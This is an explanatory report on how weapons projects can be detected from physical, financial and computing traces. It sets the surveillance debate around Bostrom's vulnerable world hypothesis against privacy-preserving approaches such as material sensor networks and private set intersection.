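# Detecting weapons preparation from physical, financial and computational traces without monitoring people

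## What traces a weapons project can leave

Detecting weapons preparation means discovering a weapons project at any stage before anyone uses the weapon, from learning and design to acquisition, production and testing. Governments and international inspectors look for traces such as the heat of a reactor, a customs form for specialised equipment or the power draw of a data centre. The field developed largely around nuclear weapons, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian sites to check that states are not diverting material to bombs. More recently, policy researchers have adapted the field's methods for proposed agreements that would limit large AI projects.

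Weapons projects differ greatly in how many traces they leave. A plutonium programme needs a reactor, while malicious software may need only one person and a laptop. Nobody would need to watch people if watching buildings, materials and emissions could catch every dangerous project.

A *signature* is an observable effect from which analysts can infer an activity. According to *MASINT* (2022), a primer from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, anything that "vibrates, makes a sound, leaves a trace, or gets hot or cold" could have one.

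### The stages of a project

A weapons project runs through roughly seven stages. Someone has an idea, people learn what they need to know, and they design the weapon. Then they acquire materials and equipment, produce the dangerous part, test it and move it. The order can vary, and some stages are optional. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), which the US Congress requested, starts its nuclear sequence with motivation and capability development. It warns that neither necessarily implies an intention to build a bomb.

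The table gives typical traces. No project leaves all of them.

| Stage | Physical traces | Financial traces | Computational traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | None | None | None, unless someone types it |
| Learning | Few | Course fees, books, salaries | Searches, downloads, chat logs |
| Design | An office or small laboratory | Software licences, salaries | Simulation runs, files, power draw |
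| Acquisition | Deliveries, stored material | Orders, payments, customs and shipping papers | Supplier databases, email |
| Production | Buildings, heat, effluent, radiation, noise | Utility bills, repair contracts | Process logs; in an AI project, chips, power draw and network traffic |
| Testing | Blast, ground tremors, missile flights | Contracts for test equipment | Instrument data, or simulations in place of a test |
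| Transport | Vehicles, containers, radiation from cargo | Freight and insurance papers | Tracking records |

A nuclear weapons project leaves most of its physical traces in the middle stage, when it produces the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Making either takes many people and a lot of time. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that uranium enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel) give off detectable emissions or need large sites, whereas the final work on the weapon fits into small laboratories. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said in MIT News' *Explained* (2018) that once a state has the material, it can assemble the weapon in an office building or even a big kitchen, and the work becomes nearly impossible to find.

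If inspectors miss a nuclear programme during production, they may never get another good chance to detect it. A nuclear test would give them one, but a state can field a workable weapon without testing it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a report for the US Congress.

Other weapons programmes are conspicuous at a different stage, or at no stage. A single ballistic missile is hard to find, but developing long-range missiles requires extensive flight testing, which observers can readily see. Chemical weapons production has few unequivocal signatures. The best is the agent itself, which has almost no civilian use, but detecting it requires taking a sample inside the plant. For biological weapons, the Office of Technology Assessment found no signature that clearly separates early offensive research from vaccine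 work, because both use the same know-how and laboratory techniques. That finding is more than thirty years old and instruments have improved since, but the two kinds of work still overlap.

### Physical, financial and computational traces

Physical traces come from the work site. A reactor heats the air or the river beside it, and small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton escape. An enrichment plant handles uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Leaks are rare, but when the gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a fine dust of uranyl fluoride.

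Financial traces are records that other parties keep for their own reasons. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that customs data could show a surge of AI chips into a region beyond what its declared data centres could need. They also suggest that governments could require banks to flag large purchases of such hardware, citing as a precedent the suspicious activity reports that American banks already file. One such report, in the early 2010s, led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. This is encouraging, but bribery is a financial crime and may be easier to detect from bank records than a weapons purchase, which can look like any other purchase.

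Computational traces matter most when a project depends mainly on computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. An analyst can roughly estimate how much computing a site has done from its energy use. The pattern of power use may also help show whether the computers are developing a model or running a finished one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). An analyst could learn far more from the computers' logs, but the owner of the machines usually holds them, so reading them requires consent, a legal order or espionage.

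Purchase records are good for finding out who has something, and physical traces for finding out where it is. The owner can be much easier to identify than the location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, partly because it had looked only for large facilities.

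### A warm roof in winter

Finding a heated building from the air is a small version of the problem of detecting a weapons project from the traces it leaves. In the winter of 1975–76, an American research institute flew a thermal scanner 1,200 feet above Ypsilanti, Michigan, and mapped the city's roof temperatures to judge how well the ceilings were insulated. Tanis and Sampson's *Application of Airborne Infrared Technology to Monitor Building Heat Loss* describes the flights.

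The extra warmth of a roof is the signature, and the heating inside is the activity an analyst infers from it. The *background* is similar warmth from ordinary causes, chiefly the day's sunshine, which roofs store and release for hours. *Aerial Thermography for Energy Conservation* (Jack 1978), a NASA guide for towns that wanted such surveys, therefore told crews to fly between nine in the evening and well after midnight, in clear, near-freezing, almost windless air. Wind pulls all surfaces towards one temperature, and dew, standing water and snow hide the heat altogether, so a scanner that detects a roof's extra warmth one night may miss it the next.

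How warm must the roof be? The *detection limit* is the smallest signal that a method can tell from background at a stated distance and false-alarm rate. The usual mathematics comes from a 1968 paper by the chemist Lloyd Currie, which NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* summarises. Let σ be the standard deviation of the background, a measure of how much it varies by chance. If the analyst knows the average background well and accepts a 5 per cent risk of each kind of error, then:

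- critical level = 1.64σ
- detection limit = 3.29σ

The critical level is the reading above which the analyst declares a detection. Background alone will exceed it 5 per cent of the time. A roof whose true extra warmth equals the critical level will give a reading below it half the time, because random error lowers readings as often as it raises them. A roof must be another 1.64σ warmer to be detected 95 per cent of the time, so the detection limit is twice the critical level.

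Scanners in the 1970s had noise of about 0.5 °C. If that were the only source of variation, the critical level would be 0.8 °C and the detection limit 1.6 °C. If unheated roofs in the town also differ by about 2 °C because of their materials or shelter from the wind, the detection limit rises to 6.6 °C. A better scanner would barely lower it, because most of the variation comes from the roofs.

Distance also affects what a thermal scanner can detect. According to Jack's figures, a typical scanner at 1,000 feet averages the temperature over a patch of roof one foot square. At 2,000 feet the patch is two feet square, four times the area, so a small hot vent is harder to distinguish from the cold tiles around it.

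A detection limit quoted without its error rates is nearly meaningless. Currie applied eight then-current definitions of the detection limit to one simple measurement of radioactivity, and the results differed by a factor of nearly a thousand.

### Strength, rarity and the right place

Whether anyone notices a project depends on how strong its signal is, how often ordinary activities produce the same signal, and whether someone is looking in the right place.

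The strength of a trace is often a poor guide to how distinctive it is. Uranyl fluoride dust leaves an extremely faint trace, but its chemical form comes only from uranium processing, so one confirmed particle would be strong evidence of that work. Kemp wanted to surround countries with cheap sensors for the dust, but in 2018 nobody had a detector that was both sensitive and cheap enough.

The heat of a data centre, by contrast, is plentiful and ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, typically an array of cooling towers, on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. This is unusual, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against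 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only packaged air-conditioning units of a type found on 43 per cent of all American commercial buildings, so its heat does not distinguish it from its neighbours.

A strong signal also does not reveal the purpose of the activity that produced it. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image of cooling systems and substations at a very large computing site in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin-mining company.

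Inspectors and intelligence agencies can miss even a strong signal if they look in the wrong place. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared, while Iraq was running a large undeclared programme. Producing nuclear material leaves more signatures than any other part of a weapons project, yet Western intelligence agencies failed to discover Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment effort before the Gulf War. The National Academies note that Iraq chose this inefficient method because the knowledge and technology were available. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

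Inspectors who have access still need to know where to look. At a known plant, an inspector can wipe a surface and have a laboratory analyse the dust. With no suspect site, inspectors would have to sample air, water or soil over up to thousands of square kilometres, then use models of wind and water flow to trace the samples back to a possible source. When the IAEA studied such wide-area sampling in the 1990s, the cost looked prohibitive. An informant or a shipping record that narrows the search to one district greatly reduces the cost, so it can be worth more than a better sensor.

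### Early warning and attack warning

These traces all come from preparation. Detecting an attack under way relies on other sources, such as missile-tracking radar, chemical alarms and hospital reports of unusual clusters of illness. By then the signal is often strong and appears where the victims are, but defenders may have only minutes or days to respond. The Office of Technology Assessment warned, however, that the use of a biological weapon could be hard to confirm, because outbreaks also happen naturally.

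A trace of preparation is useful only if someone finds it early enough to act, and the time available varies with the weapon. Producing nuclear material is slow, but the same office estimated that a multipurpose chemical plant of the right type could switch to nerve agents in weeks or months, and that biological production could take days to weeks. An annual inspection that suits a reactor would be close to useless for catching such a fast conversion in time.

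### From watching sites to watching people

Methods of detecting weapons preparation differ in how directly they observe individuals. *Site monitoring* means watching places, emissions and materials without first choosing or identifying people. *Transaction monitoring* means watching orders, shipments and payments, which usually carry a customer's name. *Person monitoring* means watching what identified individuals do, say, read or compute.

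Proposals for AI agreements already include monitoring of sites, transactions and people. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance to find hidden data centres, two include financial intelligence, and two would track where AI researchers work.

These are points on a scale, and the boundaries blur. Electricity meters, for example, can produce data at several points on it. The load of an industrial district describes a place, one customer's bill describes that customer, and minute-by-minute readings from a single home come close to describing what the people inside are doing.

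Monitoring sites is the least intrusive option, so the practical question is which projects it is enough for. It can be enough if at least one stage that the builders cannot skip produces a signature strong enough to detect, uncommon enough for inspectors to follow up each alert, and early enough to leave time to intervene. Opinions differ sharply about weapons that would take very few resources to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future weapon might need so few resources that only surveillance of everyone could stop it.

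## The view that some weapons could be stopped only by watching everyone

Bostrom bases his case for universal surveillance on what might have happened if the physics of nuclear weapons had been different. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard discovers that passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass releases the energy of the atom. Anyone with a window pane, some metal and a battery could then destroy a city. No such bomb is possible. Real nuclear bombs are hard to make because of the material they require, and the difficulty has little to do with the energy involved. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that electricity equal to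 a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices. Before physicists understood fission, they had no way of knowing that the material would be an obstacle.

### A bomb without a factory

A bomb made from glass and a battery would show almost none of the signs that nuclear inspectors look for, because it would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and therefore no reactor or enrichment plant. Someone could build it on a kitchen table. Buying the battery would leave a record, but that record would not distinguish the builder from anyone else in the country who bought one.

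Some of these traces still exist, but they are identical to the background, so an inspector outside the right house with perfect instruments could measure nothing unusual. The first distinctive physical signal would be the explosion. Until then, the bomber differs from a neighbour mending a torch only in knowledge, intent and the short time spent assembling the parts.

Governments would have few good options. Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he would have to explain it to the colleagues he wanted to silence, and each explanation would spread it further. If the American government closed every university physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly.

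In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might respond to the loss of a few cities by trying to confiscate the ingredients. He thinks they would have to leave metal alone because civilisation depends on it. They could ban glass production and seize window panes, though broken glass would lie around the landscape for a long time. Because the materials are so common, enforcing the ban would mean watching people, using paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

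### The few who would do it

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough from its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition, much like the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

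A *Type-1 vulnerability* is a technology so destructive and easy to use that, under those conditions, the *apocalyptic residual* would make devastation extremely likely. The apocalyptic residual consists of actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom also describes other vulnerabilities, such as a weapon that rewards whichever superpower strikes first. Watching private citizens would do little to reduce that danger, and he thinks it might even make wars between states worse. The case for watching everyone therefore rests mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

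The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to count as Type-1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive, so Bostrom doubts that this would count. A pathogen that took the same people a year to make would count if a single release could kill billions.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million. He has no data for this figure. He argues from the variety of human character, and points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them made one attempt that would kill a million people, police would have to stop about 85 per cent of the attempts to keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity.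 If a single attack could kill billions, police would have to stop every one.

Deterrence fails against people willing to die in the attack, because they have no reason to fear prison, even if capture is certain. Controls on materials work well against some weapons, as Bostrom accepts, but they fail when the economy needs the ingredients in too many places, or when everyone already owns them by the time somebody discovers the danger.

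Reducing the number of people with such motives would also help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one attacker or thousands. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, halving the number of potential attackers covers only about 0.3 of one range, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. That is about 10 per cent of the possibilities if they span three ranges, and 5 per cent if they span six.

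### Cameras on people

Bostrom's remaining answer is *preventive policing*, a state's capacity to intercept people before they carry out a highly illegal act. He writes that whether it could work depends on how long the preparation takes, how observable the actions are, and whether observers can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit.

Building inspectors face much the same problems, which they call warning time, detection limit and background. Watching people instead of buildings makes their actions far easier to observe, but it may not help with the other problems. A glass-and-battery bomb would look distinctive on camera, but the builder might finish it before the police arrived. A pathogen would take longer to make, but a weapons maker and a vaccine researcher might make the same hand movements on camera. Bostrom claims only that current technology, used to the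 full, could plausibly protect against "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 dangers.

He sketches an intensive version called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors, which include most indoor spaces.

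In the sketch, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He uses the $140 to illustrate what would be affordable and does not build it up from the price of cameras, computing or staff. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

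Bostrom also mentions milder versions, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might wear the tag, or the state might bar people under weak suspicion from buying the necessary equipment. Both would intrude on far fewer people, but they depend on knowing in advance who is dangerous, and a first offender who had told nobody of their plans would not be on the list.

If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, coverage would also have to be worldwide, because a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would leave everyone else exposed. Governments might have to build the system before they knew which weapon it would need to stop. Bostrom thinks building it would take many years, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory result from the previous week and leave the authorities hours or days to respond. He suggests building the capability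 early and using little of it. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intended to use it that way.

### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom offers a reason for building the Panopticon, says there are serious reasons against it, and leaves the overall judgement open. He also leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

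Bostrom accepts that narrower measures protect against some dangers. In biology these include background checks on laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers. Such measures may be especially useful early on, because a new technology may need specialised equipment for several years before an average person can master it. During that time only a small and identifiable group could misuse it. But he objects that this protection covers only some scenarios and may be temporary.

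His nuclear example is laser enrichment, which uses lasers to separate the isotopes of uranium. He would discourage research into it because any method that produces weapons material with less energy or smaller facilities weakens a barrier to proliferation. Gas centrifuges were already a step in that direction, since they replaced much larger enrichment plants. His concession matters for site monitoring because it implies that the need for large buildings and heavy power use offers protection today, and that governments have some influence over how long that protection lasts.

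### From one possible weapon to a general system

Bostrom argues that civilisation would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance to have a *general* ability to protect itself against weapons that individuals can make from readily available materials. Much of his argument depends on the word "general", because a government could want protection against the likely weapons without seeking it against every conceivable one.

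In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that surveillance is unnecessary because dangerous technologies have technological antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could defeat a bioterrorist without anyone watching laboratories. A commenter on the forum version replied that a Type-1 technology devastates civilisation by default, so assuming such a technology already means assuming that masks and vaccines will not prevent the devastation.

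That reply is correct, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on a definition. If no other defence works, then surveillance or something like it is necessary. We can't tell from the definition whether any real technology fits that description. The answer may also change, since Bostrom himself says that a protective technology can close a vulnerability.

A Type-1 weapon may also leave traces, because the category is defined by ease and destructiveness. Five people who spent a year making a Type-1 pathogen would need somewhere to work and would probably buy equipment, so watching sites or purchases might catch them. Easy nukes are an extreme case because they are catastrophic and making them is indistinguishable from ordinary life.

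Bostrom says that the case for surveillance and global governance is strong roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. That seems to overstate the case for surveillance of individuals, which depends on the probability that all three of these things happen: a Type-1 weapon appears, less intrusive monitoring and other defences fail against it, and watching people would succeed. This is lower than the probability of the whole hypothesis, which also covers dangers from states and from accidents. Nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

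### Is mass destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson 2018), he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted a historical index of weapons' lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but by that measure nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. As of 2018, Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

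The best reply is that a trend would not reveal a sudden discovery. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Ordinary fires do not burn there, so its inhabitants have no record of fire damage to extrapolate from. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spreads across the sand and burns everything in its path.

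This shows that a flat trend cannot rule out an easily made weapon, but not that such a weapon is likely. Hanson's evidence still counts, at least up to 2018, against the more common claim that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. Without that trend, the case for universal surveillance has to rest on the possibility of an easily made weapon, and the probability of one is unknown.

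Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". One unlikely catastrophe may favour stronger government while another may favour weaker government, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance without looking equally hard for new harms. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead.

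Tabarrok argues that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. He cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of their own population. A world government with total surveillance would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a motive to crush dissent.

Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and could reply that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in panic. He suggests a design in which several independent bodies must agree before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. That would reduce the risk of abuse if it worked, but he admits that its chances of working in practice need further study. States have carried out mass killings many times, which is a strong reason not to build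 the full system to stop a weapon that is still hypothetical.

### Changing the weapons or the people

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a response to Bostrom's paper in the same journal, *Global Policy*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, though Bostrom more or less treats it as one. He proposes that totalitarianism is an important reason people join it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, oppressive surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch.

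The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković does not measure the effect. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, then deradicalisation can reduce the risk only modestly. But doubling the residual would add a similarly modest amount, which also weakens the warning about surveillance.

Ćirković also objects to treating invention as a lottery. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that governments can find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Bostrom's best answer is that studying risks can spread dangerous information. The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that the map would lack some technologies until shortly before they became a threat. Even an incomplete map could help governments decide where surveillance of people is unnecessary, by identifying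 the weapons that still require a large plant or a rare material.

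## The view that sensors should track dangerous materials and not people

Some technologists take the danger of easily made weapons seriously but reject surveillance of the public. They would instead monitor dangerous materials, using sensors that detect anthrax, nerve agent or radioactive metal and record nothing about passers-by. Others have extended the idea to data, with software that searches private records for one fact and hides the rest.

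### Open Source Sensing

Christine Peterson was an early champion of this view. She coined the term "open source software" and headed the Foresight Institute, a Californian nanotechnology non-profit. Route Fifty's *Privacy and sensor networks* reports that in July 2008 she warned a convention of programmers about the privacy risks of cheap, networked sensors. Nobody had settled who would get the data, how long they could keep it, or whether governments could install secret networks in public places. She complained that when officials in Washington thought about terrorism, they thought only of surveillance.

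Foresight launched its Open Source Sensing project in 2009. Peterson said in CIOL's *Open source sensing initiative launched* that the project aimed to improve security and the environment while preserving or even strengthening privacy and civil liberties. Brad Templeton, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought that open-source methods might help but that "no easy solution stands out".

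Peterson's rule was "Let's track the problem, not the people." She wanted a sensing system to follow these principles:

- Engineers develop it in the open, as they do open-source software.
- They design it to protect privacy.
- It is verifiably limited, so outsiders can confirm what it does and does not detect.
- It detects materials of concern, such as anthrax, sarin and ricin.
- It does not track individuals, or things that are not weapons, such as illegal drugs.

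Peterson meant that the hardware, the software and the procedures should be open, but not the readings. She compared sensors to voting machines, whose workings everyone should be able to inspect without being able to look up how John Smith voted.

Peterson left out drugs for a practical reason. People who expect a sensor to expose their habits or illnesses will resist it, so a narrow list of targets makes the public more likely to cooperate. Researchers who had been measuring prescription medicines in sewage had begun to look for illegal drugs too, and Peterson asked her audience how they could hold a conference if one molecule of an illegal drug set off an alarm.

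### A backpack at Purdue

After Peterson set out principles for a sensor network, Jonathan Fischbach, a lawyer for the US government, proposed a specific one. His 2018 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* opens with an experiment at Purdue University in Indiana. In July 2007 a man carried a backpack onto the campus and hid it in a car park. It contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that could form the core of a "dirty bomb". Fifteen minutes later the state's transport department received a tip and sent a team with gamma-ray sensors attached to their mobile phones.

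A server compared each new reading with earlier measurements of the campus's normal radiation and drew a live map of the differences. The team detected raised levels within five minutes and found the backpack two minutes after that. The whole operation took twelve minutes.

The search was impressive, but the team knew there was a source to find. The experiment did not test whether a city full of phones would detect an unannounced source among months of ordinary readings. The account also comes from an interview with Fischbach, a Purdue physicist who had co-written an article promoting such a system.

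Fischbach proposes a "widely distributed detection system" in which volunteers would carry portable detectors, a central server would compare their readings with past ones, and software would combine the readings to locate the material. He argues that the system would work best in crowded places, which are also the most likely targets, because many readings give a better baseline and their random errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to a tenth and lowers the detection limit in proportion.

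Crowds also bring detectors closer to the source. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. With one randomly placed detector for every 100 square metres, the nearest will on average be 5 metres from the source. With one for every 10,000 square metres, the nearest will on average be 50 metres away, where the signal is a hundred times weaker than at 5 metres.

### The physical trail and the social trail

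Fischbach distinguishes two kinds of clues that an attacker can leave. The *physical trail* consists of substances or radiation that escape from the weapon. The *social trail* consists of messages between conspirators, money transfers, sales and shipments of components, and the travel of known weapons experts. Intelligence agencies already follow social trails.

Fischbach concludes that most plausible attacks would leave either a physical or a social trail. He argues that a sophisticated group might build a weapon that emits very little, but the effort would involve enough people, money and parts to leave a social trail. A lone attacker might confide in nobody and leave almost no social trail, but without a group's resources would probably build something cruder, which a detector could pick up.

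His argument assumes that hiding the physical trail takes resources, and that getting them involves other people. This is plausible for a dirty bomb, because its core is radioactive whoever builds it. It fails for weapons that emit nothing distinctive. Malicious software has no physical trail, and Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass and metal would have none before it exploded. Bacteria in a laboratory flask give off no radiation for a phone in the street to detect.

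Fischbach wrote in 2018 that the biggest remaining hurdle was building portable sensors for chemical and biological weapons. He hoped that handheld mass spectrometers, which identify chemicals by weighing their charged fragments, and pocket-sized DNA sequencers would soon overcome it.

Fischbach's system would also detect many weapons late. A bomb in a backpack on a crowded street may be minutes from use, whereas a plotter's social activity can give months of warning. Fischbach wanted the sensors to complement the surveillance of people, so he supports only part of Peterson's rule.

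Fischbach proposed strict legal limits to attract volunteers. People could join or leave freely. The network would collect only each detector's coordinates and readings, with nothing to identify the device. Private organisations would hold the data, and a panel from government, industry and civil-liberties groups would audit its use and investigate false alarms. The government could not use a person's own detector as evidence against them. Fischbach thought this would hinder prosecutors little, because an attacker would set off other people's detectors.

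### The bomb-sniffing dog

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that people who debate surveillance focus too much on trading privacy against security and too little on ways to have more of both. He imagines a police officer faced with a bag that may contain a bomb. The officer can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing.

An officer with a trained bomb-sniffing dog opens a bag only if the dog barks. If the dog were perfectly accurate, the officer would learn only whether the bag contained a bomb. The bag's owner can see the dog and hear whether it barks, so it is hard for the officer to lie about the result. Garfinkel's argument is about how little the sniff reveals. American courts have had to decide a separate question, which is when a sniff counts as a search.

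He thinks software can do the same job for data. A program could examine records and pass on only those that meet a set test, so that officials never see the rest. It could also blur the faces of bystanders in police video. Auditors can read a program's source code, log what it does and measure its error rate, which is hard to do for an officer's sense that somebody looks suspicious. Using a program also makes some abuses less likely, such as looking up partners and former partners, which staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) nicknamed "LoveInt".

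Garfinkel's proposal goes well beyond Peterson's. A dog smells a material, but Garfinkel's software would read records about people and protect them by restricting what officials could see. Even with that restriction, it is transaction monitoring or person monitoring in this report's terms.

### Finding one customer on three lists

Garfinkel's main example is a search for a name that appears in several databases. In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 people, almost all of them bystanders, whose phones had been near any of three banks around the times they were robbed. Only one phone had been near all three at the right times, and the FBI proved that its owner was one of the robbers.

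*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how investigators could use a technique called *private set intersection* to find the one phone without seeing the other numbers. Suppose three firms each sell one uncommon part, and investigators want to know whether anybody has bought all three. Each customer has the same identity number at every firm. Three independent agencies each choose a secret key and apply it to every number on every firm's list.

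In a toy version, applying a key means raising the number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. The three agencies' secret powers are 3, 5 and 7. The first agency turns customer 9 into 16, because 9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16. The second agency turns 16 into 6, and the third turns 6 into 3. The agencies can work in any order, because (9³)⁵ = (9⁵)³. A customer who appears on several lists therefore always ends up as the same scrambled number.

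| Firm | Customers | After all three keys |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 17 |
| B | 6, 9, 18 | 12, 3, 8 |
| C | 5, 7, 9 | 15, 19, 3 |

Only the number 3 appears in all three scrambled lists. The agencies use their keys to unscramble it, recover customer 9, and leave the other numbers scrambled.

Anyone could crack the toy version by trying every power, so a real system uses enormous numbers. The lists also arrive encrypted under all the agencies' keys, with encryption that makes the same customer look different each time. Each agency removes its layer of encryption and applies its secret power before passing the list on, so no agency sees a customer's number along the way. If the overlap is much larger than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its key. In a test with 150,000 records, the procedure took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116 minutes for an earlier version.

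The mathematics works, but the agencies have to be genuinely independent. If they all colluded, they could unscramble every name.

Using the technique to find weapons preparation would be harder than using it to find bank robbers. The robbers had already struck, so the FBI knew which places and times to compare, whereas investigators working before an attack have to guess which lists matter. Some overlaps will also be innocent. If each of three lists is a random 1 per cent of a population of five million, about five people will appear on all three by chance. Real customer lists are not random, and a legitimate laboratory may well buy related parts from the same three firms.

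Garfinkel also describes a method for detecting tax fraud, which he believed Estonia's government had used. It compares one company's reported purchases with another's reported sales and reveals only the discrepancies. A similar comparison could reveal a missing shipment of a controlled chemical without opening the firms' accounts to inspectors.

### Structured transparency

The general name for such arrangements is *structured transparency*, a term Eric Drexler proposed. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as having it to the extent that the system enforces predetermined rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge.

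Such rules are hard to enforce because anyone who receives information can usually copy it. Sharing one fact without revealing others is also hard. For example, a driving licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their name and address. A trusted supervisor can help, but someone must then oversee the supervisor. Trask and colleagues break the solution into five components, which the table applies to a network of material sensors.

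| Component | Purpose | Possible use in a sensor network |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Hides data from those who process it | The server combines encrypted readings without seeing any one phone's location |
| Output privacy | Stops people working backwards from the result | The public map is too coarse to reveal one person's journey |
| Input verification | Shows that the data are genuine | Each reading carries proof that it came from an approved detector |
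| Output verification | Shows that the processing was correct | An auditor confirms that the server ran the agreed program |
| Flow governance | Controls who can change the rules | Several bodies must agree before anyone adds a new target substance |

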